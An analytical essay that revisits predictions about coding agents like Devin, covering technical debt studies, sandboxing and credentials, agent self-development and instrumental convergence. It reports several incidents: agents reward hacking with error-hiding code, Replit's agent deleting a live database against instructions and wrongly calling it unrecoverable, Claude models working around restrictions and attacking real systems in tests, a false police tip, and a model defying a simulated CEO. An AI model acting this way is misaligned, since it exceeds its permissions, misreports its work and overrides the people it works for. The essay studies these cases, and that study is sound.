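Mowshowitz worried first about an agent that does exactly what its user asks. A senior engineer given a bad plan will often tell the manager why it won't work. Mowshowitz quoted a poster called GFodor, who predicted that managers would be relieved to replace such engineers with "shoddy AI devs who just do what they're told". Mowshowitz also expected agents to write code without considering how it would connect to the rest of a system, or what comments the next reader would need. He thought it would be hard to give them an incentive to do better.

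Cole Murray, who sets up coding agents for companies, gave an example of the incentive problem on Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, a 2026 podcast episode. Agents writing Python often look up a value in a way that avoids an error if it is missing, even when it should never be missing. The program then keeps running when it should stop and reveal the fault. Murray called this reward hacking, meaning that a model has learned to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. Many of his clients now automatically reject code with this pattern.

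GFodor also gave the best reason to think the problem might be temporary, describing a race between growing technical debt and the arrival of better agents. Some companies would automate too early and collapse, but those that recovered would do so by upgrading their agents rather than rehiring engineers.

Technical debt did build up in 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, the editor Answer.AI preferred to Devin. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared these projects with 1,380 similar ones that did not adopt it. The study dated each adoption by the first Cursor configuration file in the project's history, then compared how the two groups changed afterwards. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis, which checks code for likely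 faults without running it, rose by 30%, and code complexity rose by 41%. Both increases lasted, and a further analysis linked them to slower work later.

This design assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor. A team that adopted Cursor just as it began a burst of work on new features would break that assumption, because its output would have jumped temporarily even without Cursor. Half the adopters had three contributors or fewer, so the result may not hold for large companies. Users also supervise Cursor more closely than they supervise Devin.

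*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examines work that people had delegated completely. It covers 33,596 pull requests from five agents and 4,027 from people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025, and follows the accepted ones for 90 days. The acceptance rates below come from Kraishan's counts.

| Author | Accepted | Reverted within 90 days, if accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
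| Humans | 76% | 11.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |

Maintainers rejected nearly half of Devin's pull requests, and they reverted a larger share of the ones they merged than they did of people's. Codex's pull requests were rejected and reverted less often than people's. None of the agents' code needed more follow-up work per changed line than human code, and Kraishan concluded that the feared debt "has not materialized on these measures within this window".

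The comparison between pull request authors is rough because users may give Devin harder or easier jobs than they give Codex or do themselves. Kraishan also found reverts by searching commit messages for the file that each pull request changed most. That method misses rewrites that aren't labeled as reverts and could count the reversal of someone else's change.

These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues, because a pull request can be good on its own and still duplicate code that already exists. Murray has seen codebases end up with about 12 functions for formatting a date. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) summarises two other analyses of the dataset Kraishan used. They found more redundancy in agents' code and a link between agents and rising complexity. However, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found no significant difference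 in maintainability between agents' and people's attempts to make programs faster, although the agents' worst cases added more complexity.

Cognition had the same problem when it tried building whole products with agents that merged their own code without review, its co-founder and chief product officer, Walden Yan, said on the podcast. As of December 2025, this worked for about two weeks. After that, someone who wanted to change the colour of a button would find ten slightly different definitions of it in the code. Yan's remedy was to bring back code review. Mowshowitz was therefore right about what agents do by default, but a team that reviews the agents' code can avoid much of the damage.

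His claim about obedience has held up less well. Answer.AI's Devin spent more than a day attempting a deployment that the hosting service did not allow. By 2026, Yan said one of his favourite moments was Devin telling him he was wrong. But they disagreed about how to make a particular change. Telling a manager to cancel a project is harder, and an agent that receives only a task description may not know enough about the business to do it.

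### Access to files and accounts

Mowshowitz found it odd that nobody was discussing how to use Devin safely. He gave the example of downloading a new image model from GitHub and adjusting it, a job that ought to be harmless but requires the agent to run strangers' code on a machine that may also hold its user's passwords, files and money. His solution was to give Devin its own computer, with no important credentials on it.

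Cognition had already provided something close to this. Wu said in the launch announcement that Devin's tools ran inside a sandbox, whereas Mowshowitz pictured Devin running on his own machine. The sandbox protected the files on a user's laptop, but not the accounts that the user let Devin access. Devin needed access to the user's Notion and Google accounts for Answer.AI's first successful task, and an agent with that access can damage a spreadsheet from any machine. Withholding the credentials would have removed that risk, but Devin could not have done the task without them.

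Cognition's 2026 design, as Yan described it to Latent Space, is meant to limit this risk. Each Devin works on a full virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Yan said containers, a lighter way of separating programs, are not a true security boundary. The part that decides what to do, which Cognition calls the brain, runs elsewhere and sends commands to the machine. In simpler designs the brain runs on the same machine, which then has to hold all the agent's secrets, and Murray warned the agent could easily leak them by accident. Cognition's rule is to treat everything on the machine as available to the agent and to put only narrowly limited credentials there.

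This setup is Mowshowitz's second computer with a few credentials added, and the possible damage depends on what those credentials allow. An agent that can write to a database can also wipe it. Murray's clients want agents connected to their live databases, and he suggests using read-only credentials.

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, publicly described such a case in July 2025. He was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted the app's live database, even though he had told it to make no more changes. The agent also told him, wrongly, that the data was unrecoverable. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. A sandbox around the agent would not have prevented the loss, because the agent had legitimate access to the database. Lemkin's instruction failed because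 it was only text in the agent's input, and nothing in the system enforced it.

Better models may make such accidents rarer. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's safety reports, reports that Claude Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18–25% of a set of coding tests, compared with 40–48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The tests supply the beginning of the model's output, so these are not the rates a user should expect in normal work. Even with the lower rate, a model still needs limits on what it can reach. Mowshowitz expected many people to skip such limits unless the makers built them in, and Replit's separation of databases is the kind of default he wanted.

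### Devin's part in building Devin

*On Devin* quotes a joke by Grace Kind in which a user asks Devin to build a better Devin, then asks each new version to build the next. The user tries to go back after the fourth version and is frantically trying to shut down the eighth. Mowshowitz wrote that the first Devin could not build its successor alone, "although it would presumably help".

Devin's share of the commits (saved changes to the code) in Cognition's repositories rose from 16% in January 2026 to 80% in March, according to Latent Space. Yan said that the number of merged pull requests had grown sevenfold in two or three months, while the number of engineers had grown by about 10%.

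A share of commits shows who wrote the changes but not who decided on them. An engineer may specify a feature, reject two attempts and approve the third, and the commit still counts as Devin's. The figure also counts a corrected typo the same as a redesign. The numbers suggest, however, that the engineers' work changed. If Devin's commits grew sevenfold, as its pull requests did, human commits must have fallen by about two-thirds for its share to reach 80%. The engineers presumably spent much of the time this freed writing specifications and reviewing code, which Cognition's two-week experiment had shown to be necessary.

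The self-improvement loop is also incomplete, because Devin could write all of its own scaffolding without producing a better underlying model. Devin's developers improve the scaffolding, but much of Devin's progress has come from models that other companies trained. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Yan said, much of the work on Devin consisted of removing parts that the better model made unnecessary.

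Recursive self-improvement would require agents to do the research that produces new models. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) wrote that most people he met at the leading laboratories and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI, and increasingly use it to write tests and check code. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is well placed to know but has an interest in the answer. Coding is only part of a researcher's job. Epoch AI divides the work of researchers at a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories, and rates how far current systems automate each one.

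Agents have made progress on benchmarks of research tasks whose results are easy to verify, which led some people to think that recursive self-improvement was close. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that these tasks are too narrow to show whether it is, and concludes from two case studies that agents cannot yet do open-ended research.

Two case studies are a small sample. Agents can also speed up research by running experiments for the people who do the open-ended part. This would fit METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. Mowshowitz's "presumably help" describes the situation in late 2026 better than either full self-improvement or none.

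### From obstacles to power

Mowshowitz's last argument starts from the fact that coding agents respond to an error by looking for another way to finish. A much more capable agent that lacked the money, computing power or permission to complete a task would treat getting them as another step in the plan. These means help with almost any task, so agents with very different goals would seek the same things, a thesis known as instrumental convergence. An agent also can't finish its task if someone has switched it off, and Mowshowitz expected some agents to be difficult to turn off, whether or not anyone intended that.

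An employee who lacks permission for something can also say so and stop. Developers can train agents to do the same, and an agent that always did would never reach the later steps, however capable it became. So the argument depends on whether real agents stop when they lack permission.

Deployed agents sometimes get around the restrictions placed on them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, obtained data that required a token or a fee, or evaded limits on its tool for fetching web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Anthropic said the cases had minimal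 effect on the world and that it was changing its training. Such cases seem to be rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview found models circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses, though even that rate could mean thousands of cases in 100 million responses.

In the cases Anthropic described, Claude worked around a particular restriction to finish a particular task. This is different from seeking power, which would involve gathering resources that are useful for many purposes, or trying to keep them when people wanted them back. Anthropic did not report Claude doing anything like that.

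More serious incidents earlier in the year had the same limit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The models "never deviated" from the exercises, Anthropic wrote. They did not coordinate with other agents or hide what they had done, and in some cases they tried to stop.

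A false belief that the systems were simulated does not fully explain Claude Mythos 5's attacks. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked them, even though it acknowledged that real harm had become more likely.

The models stuck to their exercises, but this is only partly reassuring, because Mowshowitz's argument is about agents that stick to their tasks and does not require them to want power for its own sake. The exercises called for access to a few systems, and the models took it, which supports the first step of his argument. The exercises did not test the last step, which concerns what a more capable agent would do if its task required a large amount of money or computing power.

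Mowshowitz also thought that an agent like Devin would at best be aligned to its user's request, with no attempt to consider the effects on anyone else. One of the 2026 cases fits this closely. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic in October, Fortune reported. No restriction prevented Claude from filling in the form, and it did so without regard to the people who might read it.

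Other behaviour contradicts the claim. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a test in which Claude warned that a new Anthropic model seemed to have failed a safety check. A simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Claude to drop the matter, but it kept raising the alarm and helped an employee blow the whistle. The researchers had built the scenario to test obedience, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen at work. It shows that a model can put other people's interests above an instruction. This creates a different problem, because an agent that overrules its user may be mistaken.

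A commenter under *On Devin* thought the main danger was that useful agents would justify $50 billion training runs, because the resulting models would have a more immediate effect than the agents themselves. The commenter argued that companies could already train on a larger scale but would try it only if smaller models impressed them. A year of Cognition's revenue at its May 2026 rate would pay for about 1% of such a run, so the argument depends on much larger sales by the companies that make the models. It is compatible with Mowshowitz's argument, because larger models would also make agents more capable. But if the commenter is right, sandboxes and limited credentials don't reduce the main risk.

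Mowshowitz predicted that people would copy Devin, and two open-source agents modelled on it, OpenDevin and Devika, appeared within weeks. Murray later built another agent, OpenInspect, after the finance company Ramp published a blog post about its own internal agent. He wanted to see what Claude could build from the post alone, and thought the main pieces of such a system were easy to copy.

Since the scaffolding is easy to copy, an open-source agent's abilities depend mostly on the model inside it. Anthropic can retrain Claude or restrict access to it after an incident. A developer can do neither when someone runs a model with public weights on their own hardware, so that person decides what precautions to take. Mowshowitz expected somebody to use such a system for "whatever the funniest possible thing is, also the most dangerous". Even careful builders may put off safeguards. When Murray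 spoke to Latent Space, OpenInspect still ran its agent on the same machine as some of its secrets, although he thought it was better to separate them and expected to do so eventually.
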